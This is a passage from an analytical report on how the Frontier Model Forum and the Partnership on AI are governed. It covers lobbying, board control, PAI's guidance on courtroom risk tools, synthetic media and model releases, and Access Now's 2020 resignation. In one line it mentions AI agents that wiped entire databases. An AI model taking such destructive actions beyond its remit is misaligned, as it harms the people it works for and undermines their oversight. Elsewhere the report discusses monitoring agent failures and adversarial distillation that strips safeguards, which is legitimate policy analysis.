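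The record supports the FMF in this narrow sense. Trade associations must report whether they did only in-house lobbying costing $2,000 or less, and the FMF answered yes in its first return, which is consistent with having done none. The FMF also lists five public comments to the American government between September 2024 and March 2026. Four concern technical guidance on topics such as the misuse of models and the security of AI agents. The fifth responded to a request for ideas on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which covered AI policy as a whole and so came closer to politics.

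The testimony of June 2026 is the hardest case. The hearing was about how frontier models and AI agents affect cybersecurity, and one of the FMF's members had its own witness there. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) lists Sandra Joyce, a vice president at Google, beside Meserole. He told the subcommittee that he would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures". He named no bill and asked for no vote. But he did tell policymakers what they should do:

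- They should strengthen existing channels for sharing information about AI risks instead of creating entirely new ones.
- They should clarify what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and when information that companies volunteer to the government may become public.
- They should deal with adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one without its developer's permission. The copy gains the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards.

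All three requests have a reasonable public argument behind them, and all three also benefit the FMF's members. A new channel takes time to earn trust, and the FMF runs one of the existing channels. Uncertainty about antitrust law can discourage useful warnings, and clearer guidance would protect the FMF's members. A copied model without safeguards is dangerous, and distillation also lets competitors copy products that cost the members a great deal to build. Meserole said that any effort to secure critical infrastructure would fail without a parallel effort against adversarial distillation. A lobbyist for the same companies could have made all three requests, but would probably have asked for a particular law as well.

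PAI has been just as willing to advise governments, and has sometimes been blunter. In 2020 it published a paper arguing that officials should not use PATTERN, a risk assessment tool for federal prisoners that PAI considered racially biased. PAI dates its entry into "the policy sphere" to 2023, when its first policy forum led to a Policy Steering Committee. It later added a European committee, and by 2024 its senior staff included a managing director of public policy. This work is plainly meant to influence what governments do, though it is not necessarily lobbying as tax law defines it, and a charity may do some lobbying anyway.

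The two bodies' promises on lobbying also have different backing. PAI would risk its charitable status if it lobbied heavily. The FMF is limited by its own policy, which its board could presumably change and which does not stop the six companies from lobbying separately.

### Who can block what

Outsiders have no vote or veto at the Frontier Model Forum. A developer that wants to join has to present its evidence to an organisation whose directors all work for its competitors.

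The FMF's governance page does not state how the board votes, so it is unclear whether a single member can block a decision. One company could not stop the other five under a simple majority rule, but each has a veto in practice if the directors work by consensus, as small boards often do. Members also have some influence through their fees. If the fees are equal, a company's departure after its three years would cut the FMF's income by a sixth.

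PAI's first board was split evenly between company and outside directors. If all six outside directors had opposed a proposal, they could have blocked it with a tie, but they could not have forced the companies to accept a rule they disliked. At the FMF, nobody outside the companies can block a proposal.

Most partners have never had a board seat and can only argue their case or leave. PAI loses dues when a company leaves, but only a name on its partner list when a non-profit does. PAI's net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered about ten months of spending if all the large donors had left together. Access Now, a digital rights group, left and complained that civil society's role in PAI was shrinking.

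## How the Partnership on AI writes guidance and what came of it

Most partners have no seat on PAI's board, so their best chance to influence PAI is to help draft its guidance. They can debate a text for a year, but PAI's staff have the main say over the wording, and no partner has to follow the finished guidance.

### From a topic to a published text

PAI has described in some detail how it wrote two of its texts. The first is about AI-generated media (Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*) and the second about releasing general-purpose models (Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*). Both went through roughly the same steps:

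1. PAI picked a topic. It had already worked on manipulated media for years, and one of its steering committees began the work on general-purpose models in 2022.
2. Staff formed a working group of people from partner organisations. The group on media met every two weeks during 2022.
3. Staff led the drafting. For the media text, PAI calls itself the "primary arbiter" of the language.
4. Partners and the public commented. For the model guidance, public comment came after PAI had released a first version.
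5. PAI published the text. It added to the model guidance that nobody should read it as the view of any contributor or organisation.
6. Companies decided for themselves whether to follow it. PAI does not audit or certify them, and it compares the media text to "a constitution, not a set of laws".

The disclaimer in the fifth step probably makes it easier to bring competitors together. It also lets a company help write a practice without promising to adopt it.

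PAI names the 15 members of the working group that helped write its guidance on model releases. Eight of them, just over half, worked for companies that would have to follow the guidance: Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five came from research institutes and policy organisations, and two were PAI staff. No union, consumer group or human rights group was represented in the group, although people from more than 40 institutions took part in the wider process and someone from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sat on the steering committee.

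### Risk assessment tools in American courts

A risk assessment tool is a statistical model that turns facts about a defendant, such as age and criminal record, into a score. Judges use the score to estimate whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime, and so decide whether to hold them in jail before trial. In 2018 California passed Senate Bill 10, which would have replaced cash bail with such tools across the state. The law prompted PAI to study the tools. In April 2019 PAI published its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, to which around 30 to 40 partner organisations contributed suggestions or text. VentureBeat's *Partnership on AI* described the report as one of the first "public and declarative actions" PAI had taken.

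PAI set ten requirements that governments should meet before using the tools any further. For example, designers should measure and reduce bias and show how uncertain each prediction is. Judges and lawyers should have training in the tools' limits, and outside researchers should be able to examine the data and design.

The first requirement, that the training data measure what the tool is meant to predict, may be the hardest to meet. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but the data record arrests. Black Americans are much more likely than white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, though the two groups use it at similar rates. The predictions of a tool trained on arrests therefore partly reflect how the police behave. Designers could try to correct the data with an independent source, such as surveys of crime victims, but PAI knew of no tool whose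 makers had done so.

A model can also be highly accurate and still miss every violent offender. In PAI's example, 1% of a population will commit a violent crime, so a model that predicts that nobody will is right 99% of the time.

An "overwhelming majority" of the experts PAI consulted thought the tools were not ready for decisions to jail people. In its press release *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards* (2019), PAI recommended that policymakers either avoid using the tools for such decisions or find ways to meet the requirements. PAI's members could not agree on whether any future tool could justly keep someone in jail without an individual hearing. *Peter Eckersley's homepage* describes the same split in the group he helped convene, which reached consensus only on the requirements.

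It is hard to find a court that acted on the report. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn said in the press release that, as far as Upturn knew, no American jurisdiction was close to meeting the report's requirements. California had put its law on hold before the report came out, because opponents had forced a referendum. PAI's ten-year timeline leaves out the report but includes the 2020 paper against the federal PATTERN tool.

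### Ochigame's charge

Rodrigo Ochigame had been a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, a PAI member. In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), he argued that PAI's recommendations consistently matched what its corporate members wanted. In his account, technology companies can accept voluntary principles, or mild laws that require technical adjustments, but they oppose laws that restrict or ban a product. By listing conditions for using risk assessment tools responsibly, PAI implied that better engineering could make the tools acceptable.

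Ochigame's account drew on internal emails. In November 2018 PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement on Senate Bill 10 and wrote that there was "room to impact this legislation". The next month he and three colleagues objected that the draft treated a question of justice as a problem of better data. One colleague wrote that no non-profit had any power in PAI and that their names only gave it legitimacy. Ochigame urged the lab's director, Joichi Ito, to pull the lab out of PAI. Ito complained privately that PAI would "water down stuff we try to say" about the tools, but the lab remained a member.

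PAI does not seem to have published a direct reply, but its report rebuts part of the charge. PAI tells officials to compare the tools, where possible, with other reforms to the justice system as well as with judges' current decisions, which might lead an official to buy no tool at all. PAI also discusses whether it is ever right to jail someone because of how other people with similar records behaved, a question that better data would not resolve. The advice to avoid the tools entirely is also much stronger than the line Ochigame quotes from the final text, in which PAI reports that many experts want an individual hearing before any detention. He and his colleagues had objected to a draft, and some of the difference may be due to them.

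Other evidence supports him. The recommendation leaves governments a second option, and PAI called its list "minimum requirements for responsible deployment". Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that had helped put pretrial risk assessments into use, said days later that it agreed with PAI's principles (*Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations*, 2019). Either PAI had persuaded a supporter of the tools to accept higher standards, or the standards were loose enough for supporters to keep using the tools.

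The claim about company interests is weaker than the claim about framing. By Ochigame's own account, none of the major companies in PAI sold pretrial tools, so harsh advice did them no harm. He thought this was why PAI could make concessions. Facial recognition, which PAI covered in a later paper, was a much larger market, and all five founding companies operated in it. It was therefore a better test of whether PAI would recommend limits that hurt them.

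### The AI Incident Database

In 2020 PAI launched the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports of AI failures. Unlike PAI's other outputs, it contains no recommendations for companies. Its value depends on people adding reports and developers learning from them.

The Partnership on AI counts more than 1,000 reports in the database and calls it an "essential tool" for researchers and developers, but PAI's timeline gives no example of a developer who fixed a system after consulting it. The database also cannot show how common failures are, because nobody knows how many go unreported. Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, says that the prevalence of harms and serious incidents is still unknown.

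### Labels for AI-generated media

PAI published its Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media in February 2023, after consulting more than 50 organisations. It defines synthetic media as realistic images, video or sound generated or altered, usually with AI. The text contains 20 practices for people who build the tools, create the content or distribute it.

Many of the practices concern disclosure. Direct disclosure is a notice the audience can see or hear, such as a label or watermark on a video. Indirect disclosure is information embedded in the file, such as metadata or a cryptographic record of where the file came from. PAI asks toolmakers to support both, and asks creators to tell their audience how they got consent from the people they depict, with an exception for reasonable satire and art. It asks platforms to label synthetic content when they are confident they have detected it,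 and to act promptly against harmful content once they know about it, for example by removing it or showing it to fewer people.

Ten organisations backed the framework at launch, and the number later rose to 18. They include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and the human rights group WITNESS. Supporters agreed to join discussions and contribute a case study every year on how the practices applied to a real problem. This is a heavier duty than PAI's tenets impose, and outsiders can check whether supporters met it.

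They met it in part. Ten supporters delivered case studies in March 2024, five more followed in November, and the last three came from Google and the non-profits Meedan and Code for Africa. According to the Partnership on AI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*, each of the 18 submitted one case study, and PAI was then about to stop collecting them in that format. Even the supporters who had joined at the start therefore reported only once, not annually.

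The case studies describe how the BBC used AI to swap the faces of interviewees who needed to stay anonymous, and how CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, considered using AI to hide a source's identity but decided against it. OpenAI described building disclosure into every image from its DALL-E generator, and TikTok described new rules for labelling AI content. WITNESS analysed a social media account, run by others, that used AI to depict how children who disappeared under Argentina's military junta might look today. The project was well-intentioned, but its images carried no clear disclosure that they were synthetic (Partnership on AI's *How Truepic used disclosures to help authenticate cultural heritage imagery*).

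It is much less clear that the framework caused any of these decisions. PAI's own summaries attribute Meta's label change to user feedback and Google's approach to the company's own research. The organisations also chose and wrote up their own cases. The Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media Case Study Template* (2024) requires a supporter to explain its role and objectives, but a question about internal or external tensions over the policy is only "suggested". A company could therefore leave out the disagreements most useful for understanding how it reached its decision.

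In one of the case studies, Stanford researchers found that direct disclosure, the main technique, does little about AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A label tells viewers that an image is synthetic, but people who make or seek out such material are unlikely to care. PAI deserves some credit for publishing a case study that shows the limits of its own advice.

### Guidance for releasing models

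PAI released its Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment on 24 October 2023, about a week before the British government's AI safety summit (Partnership on AI (2023)). A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The guidance has up to 22 guidelines, and developers choose a capability tier and a type of release to see which ones apply.

| Capability tier | Main test | PAI's examples |
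|---|---|---|
| Specialised narrow purpose | Does one well-defined task, with little risk of misuse elsewhere | Music generators |
| Advanced narrow and general purpose | Works across many contexts, makes convincing synthetic content or could assist an attack | GPT-4, Claude, voice impersonation |
| Paradigm-shifting or frontier | Significantly more capable than the current state of the art | Extremely large models that handle several kinds of data |

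The four types of release are research releases, closed development inside a company, restricted access through the developer's servers, and open access. With open access, anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and the developer cannot take them back.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) generally makes more recommendations for models that are more capable and more widely available. In *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), only frontier models with restricted access are subject to all 22 guidelines. PAI gives no checklist for open frontier models. It advises developers to start with restricted access and consider opening the model later, if they can show that the safeguards are adequate.

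PAI put GPT-4, one of the most capable models of 2023, in the middle tier, so the full checklist was written mainly for models that did not yet exist. The top tier also depends on comparison with the state of the art, so under a literal reading a model leaves that tier once rivals catch up, though it is as dangerous as before.

#### A worked example: Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos is an example, assuming customers can reach it only through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on Anthropic's servers. The test results Meserole gave Congress probably make it a significant advance on the state of the art at the start of 2026, which is one of PAI's criteria for the top tier. Another criterion is the ability to act directly in the world, and one of the tests was of AI agents. The release type is restricted access, so all 22 guidelines apply.

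Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) gives a checklist for this combination. With the last few guidelines from the 2023 list, Anthropic would have to do the following:

- **During research and development:** look for new risks, including dangerous capabilities such as persuasion; start with smaller models and test at each stage; check for weaknesses that could let someone steal or manipulate the model; write a "pre-systems card" before research begins, with the plans for training data and safety tests; and set up oversight that can decide against a release.
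- **Before release:** test the model internally for bias and misuse; give outside researchers enough access, computing power and time to test it too; have experts attack it to find flaws, a practice called red teaming; publish a "key ingredient list" covering matters such as computing power and training data; give customers instructions for building on the model safely; and restrict unsafe uses through identity checks, usage limits and content filters.
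- **After release:** monitor the model; set up channels for reporting incidents and tell regulators about critical ones; decide in advance when to restrict, suspend or retire the model; and work with others on standards for reporting how people use and misuse it.
- **For society at large:** support inspection by third parties; pay the workers who label data above their local living wage; examine effects on human rights; collect feedback from those affected; measure and disclose environmental costs; disclose synthetic content; and measure and disclose severe risks to jobs.

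PAI also recommends steps beyond the minimum. Anthropic could write a "safety case", an argument for why the model is safe enough to develop, and pay outsiders who find security flaws.

The list covers far more than weapons and cyberattacks, but few items set a measurable standard. PAI does not say how capable a model must be before its developer should withhold it, or how many days outside testers need. Anthropic could leave details out of its ingredient list if it judged that publishing them carried "sufficient risk of harm". The living wage is an exception, since an auditor could compare it with workers' pay. PAI notes that robust third-party auditing is still an "open challenge", so on many points the developer would be judging its own compliance.

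#### What happened to the guidance

PAI followed up on the public comments with Partnership on AI (2024), which dealt with the risks of open models, and with the November 2024 version of its guidance, which extended the advice to companies that adapt models, host them or build applications on them. PAI also promoted its guidance as a source for European rules on general-purpose AI (Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*). The OECD lists the guidance in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI (OECD's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*), which may help developers find it but does not show that they use it.

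There is less evidence of adoption than for the media framework. PAI's website carries ten statements of support, all from people who sat on PAI's board, its steering committee or the working group. None includes a promise that a company will follow the guidelines. PAI had planned to publish yearly examples of the guidance in use, as it did for synthetic media, but its project page, *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, lists a workshop with MLCommons and several papers, and no company case studies.

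In 2025 PAI published a method for tracking progress. A May 2026 report built on that method and the guidance to examine 13 model providers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and the large American developers. Smith writes that more information than ever is available on how people use the models and how the models might affect jobs. This finding is useful for judging the industry, but it does not show whether the guidance prompted any company to disclose more.

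### AI agents and other work since 2025

PAI has since turned to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It published three texts on them in September 2025 (Partnership on AI, *AI Agents*). One offers a framework for detecting an agent's failures in real time, another analyses the legal and policy tools that governments might use across borders, and the third deals with preparing for agent governance. Real-time detection matters because an agent, unlike a chatbot, may act on its mistake before anyone sees it. PAI's list of warnings from 2025 includes agents that wiped entire databases (Partnership on AI).

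In 2026 PAI set out six priorities for AI policy, putting first the infrastructure for governing agents, including security protocols and privacy safeguards. It also published *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, which reports that software frameworks for building agents do not consistently produce the records businesses need to monitor them (Partnership on AI). This is more specific than most of PAI's earlier advice, because a framework's makers can add a missing record and a customer can check that they have. Another publication maps the organisations that assess AI systems and recommends ways to strengthen their work.

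PAI's other work continues older themes. The Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) argues that companies' transparency efforts largely leave out effects on workers, and that workers should take part in those efforts. PAI has also begun a programme on AI and human connection, which grew out of its work on media. Its strategic plan for 2027 to 2031 focuses on trust, well-being and shared prosperity.

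### Who cites PAI, and who changed what they do

The Partnership on AI's (PAI's) own timeline lists governments and companies that have used its work. The White House's AI Bill of Rights cited ABOUT ML, PAI's project on documenting machine learning systems, in 2022. Several American agencies cited PAI's policy work in 2024, including the Department of Labor, the State Department and the standards agency NIST. These citations show that officials read PAI's work and found it useful, but not that any agency changed a rule because of it. The timeline does not identify which passages the agencies relied on.

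Meta cited PAI's norms for publishing research when it released its OPT-175B language model in 2022, but it might have released the model in the same way without them. Three organisations, including the software company Intuit and the UN's humanitarian office, went further and joined pilots of ABOUT ML that examined their transparency practices.

The clearest change of practice in PAI's timeline is that Google DeepMind adopted PAI's recommendations on hiring people to label and check data for AI systems. It did so in 2022, the year after PAI published its resources on the subject. Adopting recommendations goes further than citing them, and these cover things an outsider could measure, such as pay. But the timeline does not show what the workers earned before or afterwards.

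## Why Access Now left the Partnership on AI

In May 2019 the Partnership on AI (PAI) admitted nine new partners, including Access Now, an international digital rights group. Access Now resigned 17 months later. It published its reasons for joining and for leaving, so we can compare what a civil society member wanted from PAI with what it thought it got.

When Access Now joined PAI, it wrote that ethical principles such as fairness and the prevention of harm "can only be a first step", and that governments also had to enforce existing safeguards and create new, binding ones. It planned to contribute research on how AI affects human rights, develop recommendations for companies' daily work, and press for enforcement and accountability. Access Now could pursue the research and recommendations through PAI, but PAI had no means of enforcing anything.

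### The resignation letter

On 13 October 2020 Access Now published its letter of resignation to PAI's leaders. The tone was friendly, and the group said that it had learned from its peers. Access Now gave four reasons for going:

1. Civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in PAI.
2. PAI had not changed the attitudes of member companies or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically.
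3. PAI's members disagreed so radically that its publications were of little use to Access Now. The group wanted human rights impact assessments, red lines, and a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. It did not expect PAI to come round to these positions.
4. More governments were open to bans, so Access Now could achieve more elsewhere.

The third reason could justify leaving on its own. A group that mainly wants a ban gains little from a body that will not support one, even if the group's role there is growing and companies listen to it.

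### Whether civil society's role was shrinking

Non-profits still outnumbered companies in the partnership. Partnership on AI's *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) lists 50 non-profits, 21 academic partners and 23 companies. Of the four partners that Partnership on AI (2020) welcomed the following May, only SoftBank was a company. The non-profits were a mixed group, however, and included the BBC and the foundation of a software trade association as well as Amnesty International.

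Access Now complained about influence, but it gave no example of something civil society had once done in PAI and no longer did. PAI's growth may partly explain the complaint. It hired 21 people in 2019 and had an in-house research programme. If staff did more of the research and drafting, every partner, including the companies, had less to do. But the companies lost less from this because they could still decide whether to follow the finished guidance.

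The Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* says that non-profits hold half of PAI's board seats, but that directors do not decide what individual projects conclude. This rule stops a company's director from burying an unwelcome finding, but it also stops a non-profit's director from making PAI take a stand. PAI rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, as VentureBeat (2020) noted in its report on the resignation, so outsiders could not easily see who had shaped a text. Access Now may well have been right that its role was shrinking, but the public evidence neither confirms nor refutes this.

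### Definitions without a position

In 2017, Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* raised the question of how much influence the new non-profit members would have when PAI's advice conflicted with companies' business interests. Facial recognition was one subject where the two could conflict, since Amazon and Microsoft were among its best-known vendors.

PAI held workshops on facial recognition between September 2019 and January 2020, and in February 2020 it published *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems*. The paper explains that the software turns a face into a template, a list of numbers describing its features, and compares it with the templates of known people. Each comparison gets a match score, typically between 0 and 1. Developers or users choose a threshold, and the software reports a possible match for any score above it. A lower threshold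 leads the software to pick out more of the wrong people, while a higher one makes it miss more people who are in the database. PAI warned that even a score of 1 does not mean that two pictures show the same person.

This explanation could help a legislator assess a vendor's claims about accuracy. PAI also supplied a long list of questions to ask, including whether the people in the database had consented and whether something other than facial recognition could do the same job. But it declared specific policy recommendations "out of the scope" of the paper. Its definition of facial recognition also excluded software that guesses a person's race, age or emotions, since such software does not identify anyone. A facial recognition ban that used this definition would not cover those products.

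Access Now welcomed the paper at the time. Its statement in the Partnership on AI's *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020) called PAI's work on definitions "an important contribution to the debate", but also asked for red lines where nobody should develop or deploy facial recognition. Amnesty International described agreement on terms as a "vital first step towards concrete action".

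By October PAI still had no position on whether anyone should use the technology. This was partly its own choice, since it did not need every member's consent to take a position. PAI says that partners contribute to its conclusions but "never individually dictate" them, and it had opposed the PATTERN tool for federal prisoners that year. Access Now had good reason to expect that PAI would not support a ban.

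### What the moratoria of June 2020 show

Three of PAI's founding companies pulled back from facial recognition in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM told Congress that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon and Microsoft said they would temporarily stop selling the technology to American police, as VentureBeat reported.

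Some companies had therefore changed their positions four months before Access Now resigned, but the moratoria are weak evidence that PAI influenced them. PAI had not recommended a moratorium, and the timing fits the protests much better than the workshops, which had finished in January. When PAI's executive director, Terah Lyons, defended its influence that October, the examples VentureBeat reported did not include the moratoria, though they would have been the most impressive. Employees who had attended the workshops might still have argued for the moratoria inside their companies, but there is no public evidence that they did.

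Amazon's and Microsoft's decisions also fell well short of what Access Now wanted, because they were temporary and covered only police in one country. But companies had given up sales within weeks under public pressure, while PAI's five months of workshops had led to a paper of definitions. This supports Access Now's belief that it could achieve more by campaigning.

Access Now did not have to leave PAI to campaign. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, were PAI members in 2020, and all three had led or supported bans on facial recognition in cities, state legislatures or Congress. Leaving freed up Access Now's staff time and meant it no longer had to lend PAI its name.

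Since leaving, Access Now has focused mainly on influencing governments. In Europe it campaigned for a full ban on biometric mass surveillance. The European Union's AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places but allows exceptions. In July 2026 the group spoke in a session on human rights at the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance (Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2026)). It is impossible to know how much of this work it would have done as a PAI member.

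### PAI's reply

Lyons answered the letter in an interview with VentureBeat. She said that PAI was working closely with technology companies to change their behaviour and hoped to see results over the next year. She described the process as a "learning journey" and said that consensus among such different members was hard to reach and that PAI could not rush it. PAI was young, she said, with only two years of programme work behind it, and meaningful change in industry practice "takes a lot of time to accomplish".

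She also said that the groundwork was already showing results in "incremental choices" by corporate members. Facebook and Microsoft, for example, had taken part in a deepfake detection challenge that PAI oversaw. She believed that PAI's work on fairness, accountability and transparency had influenced how companies thought about these problems and handled them internally, but she declined to name the companies and organisations that had taken part.

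On facial recognition, Lyons said that PAI decided case by case where it could have the most impact, and would not always be best placed to take a stance. It tried instead to keep debates well informed and to help its members discuss hard questions directly with one another.

Lyons's request for more time was reasonable. Her examples were less persuasive. Joining a contest to detect fake videos does not require a company to restrict its own products, and nobody outside PAI could check its influence on companies she would not name. Two months later, PAI announced that Lyons was leaving, so her successor had to deliver the results. The clearest change of practice that PAI now claims is Google DeepMind's adoption of its advice on hiring data workers in 2022. That was later than Lyons had hoped, although it fits her point that such changes are slow.

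### The charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing means making voluntary ethical commitments to look responsible and avoid binding laws. The subtitle of Rodrigo Ochigame's 2019 article in The Intercept accuses large technology companies of manipulating academia "to avoid regulation", and he counted PAI among the means they used. Access Now did not use the term in its letter or accuse anyone of bad faith. It complained that PAI did not work for its purposes, which could be true even if every company had joined sincerely.

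PAI's record fits the charge in one respect. It had been blunt about courtroom risk assessment tools but gave no advice on whether to use facial recognition, which several of its large members sold. VentureBeat also reported that PAI had produced no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies. A House subcommittee had concluded the week before that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, all PAI members, were monopolies. PAI did have a new project on sharing power and wealth more equally.

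Disagreement among PAI's members could explain just as well why it took no position on facial recognition. Its paper cited an ACLU coalition's call for a federal moratorium alongside statements from Google, IBM and Microsoft on how to regulate the technology. A body with all of these members will struggle to endorse any one position. The companies benefit either way, because PAI does not advise anyone to stop buying their products.

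There is less evidence that PAI's existence held back any law. Cities banned facial recognition while PAI was explaining the technology, and some PAI members helped them. Membership did not keep these groups quiet, if companies had hoped it would.

A later decision by Google illustrates why Access Now wanted binding rules. In early 2025 the company revised the ethical guidelines that had kept its AI out of surveillance and weapons, a change that Access Now's *AI Action Summit* criticised. Google had written the guidelines itself and could change them without anyone's approval, and it remained a PAI partner after doing so.

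### Who else left

Few other departures are documented, and Access Now is apparently the only civil society group that publicly explained why it left. Human Rights Watch joined in 2017 but is missing from PAI's partner list of January 2020. VentureBeat still described it as a member that October, perhaps from an older list. Amnesty International, EFF and UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, were on the January 2020 list but are not on the one PAI published in March 2026.

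These groups may have left in protest, but they may also have let their membership lapse when a budget ran out or an interested employee moved on, so they should not be counted as four more resignations for Access Now's reasons. Their absence still matters because PAI has lost some of the best-known organisations that could vouch for it to campaigners. The ACLU, the free expression group Article 19, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and WITNESS all remain. The MIT Media Lab also remains, although Ochigame had urged it to leave.

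### Why WITNESS stayed

WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights, joined in November 2018. Gregory (2018), in *WITNESS joins the Partnership on AI*, explained that it wanted to give marginalised people a part in how companies develop AI and to put ethical questions about when to use AI first. WITNESS immediately gained an influential role as co-chair of a working group that began with AI and the media.

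A year later Sam Gregory, programme director of WITNESS, said that PAI's work had helped WITNESS and other partners find ways to prepare for malicious synthetic media and work together on a response "not centered just on the Global North". Christina Colclough of UNI Global Union praised PAI's "invaluable spaces" for meeting and learning. Amnesty's Anna Bacciarelli said that the facial recognition meetings had been "critical in furthering" its own analysis. PAI published all three statements, so they were unlikely to be harsh, and two of the three organisations have since left PAI. But the statements describe real benefits. A campaign group can learn how a technology works from the people who build it and get to know the employees it will later need to persuade.

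How much a group gains from a body that works by agreement probably depends on what it wants from companies. WITNESS wanted platforms and toolmakers to detect and label fake videos, and many companies wanted this too because deepfakes threatened trust in their services. Access Now wanted companies to stop selling a product, a request to which such a body is much less suited.

### The walkout of 2015

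Privacy groups had tried to negotiate with companies over facial recognition before PAI existed. In December 2013 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, announced talks between companies and privacy advocates. NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process* describes the aim as a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct" for commercial uses of the technology. Companies could choose whether to adopt the code, but regulators could enforce it against those that did.

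Nine privacy advocates, including EFF, the ACLU and CDT, walked out together in June 2015 after 16 months of talks. In a joint statement published by EFF (2015), they said they had asked, at a minimum, that people be able to walk down a public street without companies they had never heard of tracking them and identifying them by name. The industry side would not agree that companies needed consent even in that case. EFF pointed out that Illinois and Texas already required consent by law.

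The groups blamed the deadlock on the lack of a basic privacy law. The White House had meant the talks to accompany one, but Congress never passed it. Without the law, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Advocates Quit Commerce Department Facial Recognition Talks*, companies had no incentive to accept meaningful protections. A company may prefer to help write a code if it expects a law to follow, but otherwise it can refuse. Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University added that the industry associations were defending a weaker position than many of their members held, since most leading companies already turned facial recognition on only for customers who chose it (CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*).

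After they left, the remaining participants met three more times and finished in June 2016 with three pages of best practices, which industry groups praised, according to the National Law Review. The document did not require companies to ask for consent and only "encouraged" them to consider matters such as whether someone could use the data to decide who gets a job or a loan. Consumer Federation of America, one of the groups that had left, wrote in its *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) that the document offered "scant guidance for businesses and no real protection for individuals". The group thought the document helped to make the case for legislation.

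The advocates who walked out in 2015 had asked for much less than the ban on facial recognition that Access Now wanted five years later, and they still didn't get it. This makes PAI's silence on the technology less surprising. But the walkout did not turn all advocacy groups against working with companies. The ACLU, CDT and EFF all joined PAI in 2017.

### The choice between staying and leaving

A civil society group gives a joint body credibility just by being listed as a member. The Partnership on AI has advertised that more than half its partners are non-profits, and a company can point to that figure when critics accuse it of writing its own rules. The group gets influence in return only if companies care whether it stays. If they are sure it will never leave, they can listen to it without changing what they do.

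A threat to leave works better when several groups make it together. After the 2015 walkout, Bedoya said nobody could honestly call the NTIA talks "multistakeholder", because no active consumer group remained. Access Now was one of about 50 non-profits in PAI, paid no dues and left by itself, so PAI could still call itself a multi-stakeholder body. If the ACLU, Amnesty and EFF had joined Access Now in setting a deadline for PAI to take a position on facial recognition, they would have been much harder to ignore.

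A group can carry out a threat to leave only once, and it then loses access to meetings and drafts. EFF tried to limit this loss when it left the Global Network Initiative, a joint body of companies and civil society groups concerned with free expression and privacy online. After the 2013 disclosures about US National Security Agency surveillance, EFF felt it could not vouch for the credibility of the Initiative's assessments, but it promised to keep advising it from outside (Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative*).

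Staying in PAI takes a small group a lot of time. If a digital rights group has two people working on AI and each spends one day a week on PAI's meetings and drafts, PAI takes up a fifth of the group's work on AI. For a large company, the same two days a week are a negligible share of staff time. Free membership does not make up for those hours. EFF had given the same reason for quitting the NTIA talks, saying it no longer considered them an effective use of its resources.

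### Civil society's part in PAI since 2020

PAI has since put more effort into involving the people AI affects, though it had planned some of this before Access Now resigned. In January 2020 it announced a fellowship to bring under-represented groups into all its work, and that December it wrote about a related project, Methods for Inclusion. Its *Making AI Inclusive* later set out principles for consulting the public. One is that taking part is a form of labour that deserves recognition, and another is that those who consult must deal with unequal power. Both would address small groups' complaints about joint bodies, but PAI wrote them as advice for AI developers, not as rules for its own dealings with partners.

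In 2025 PAI added guidance on inclusive AI and guidelines for involving people in how their demographic data is collected. It acknowledged in its annual report that people affected by AI were still missing from critical conversations.

Its membership has also grown and become more varied. In March 2026, PAI listed about 140 partners, roughly 25 of them companies. Newer members include Data Privacy Brasil and the Africa-based Data Economy Policy Hub (Partnership on AI), and Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse. Companies supplied 53% of PAI's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy the other 47%.

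PAI now discloses more about who writes its texts. In its 2020 facial recognition paper, it thanked contributors without naming them, but it named everyone in the working group for its 2023 guidance on releasing models. The companies still do not have to answer civil society's comments on a draft or explain why they ignore PAI's advice.

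## How the Frontier Model Forum writes technical guidance

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) draws on experts from its six member companies and on outside specialists to write its guidance. It has no civil society members to debate the drafts. By the end of July 2026, the FMF had published 18 issue briefs, which are short papers on a single question, and five longer technical reports.

### From expert meetings to a published text

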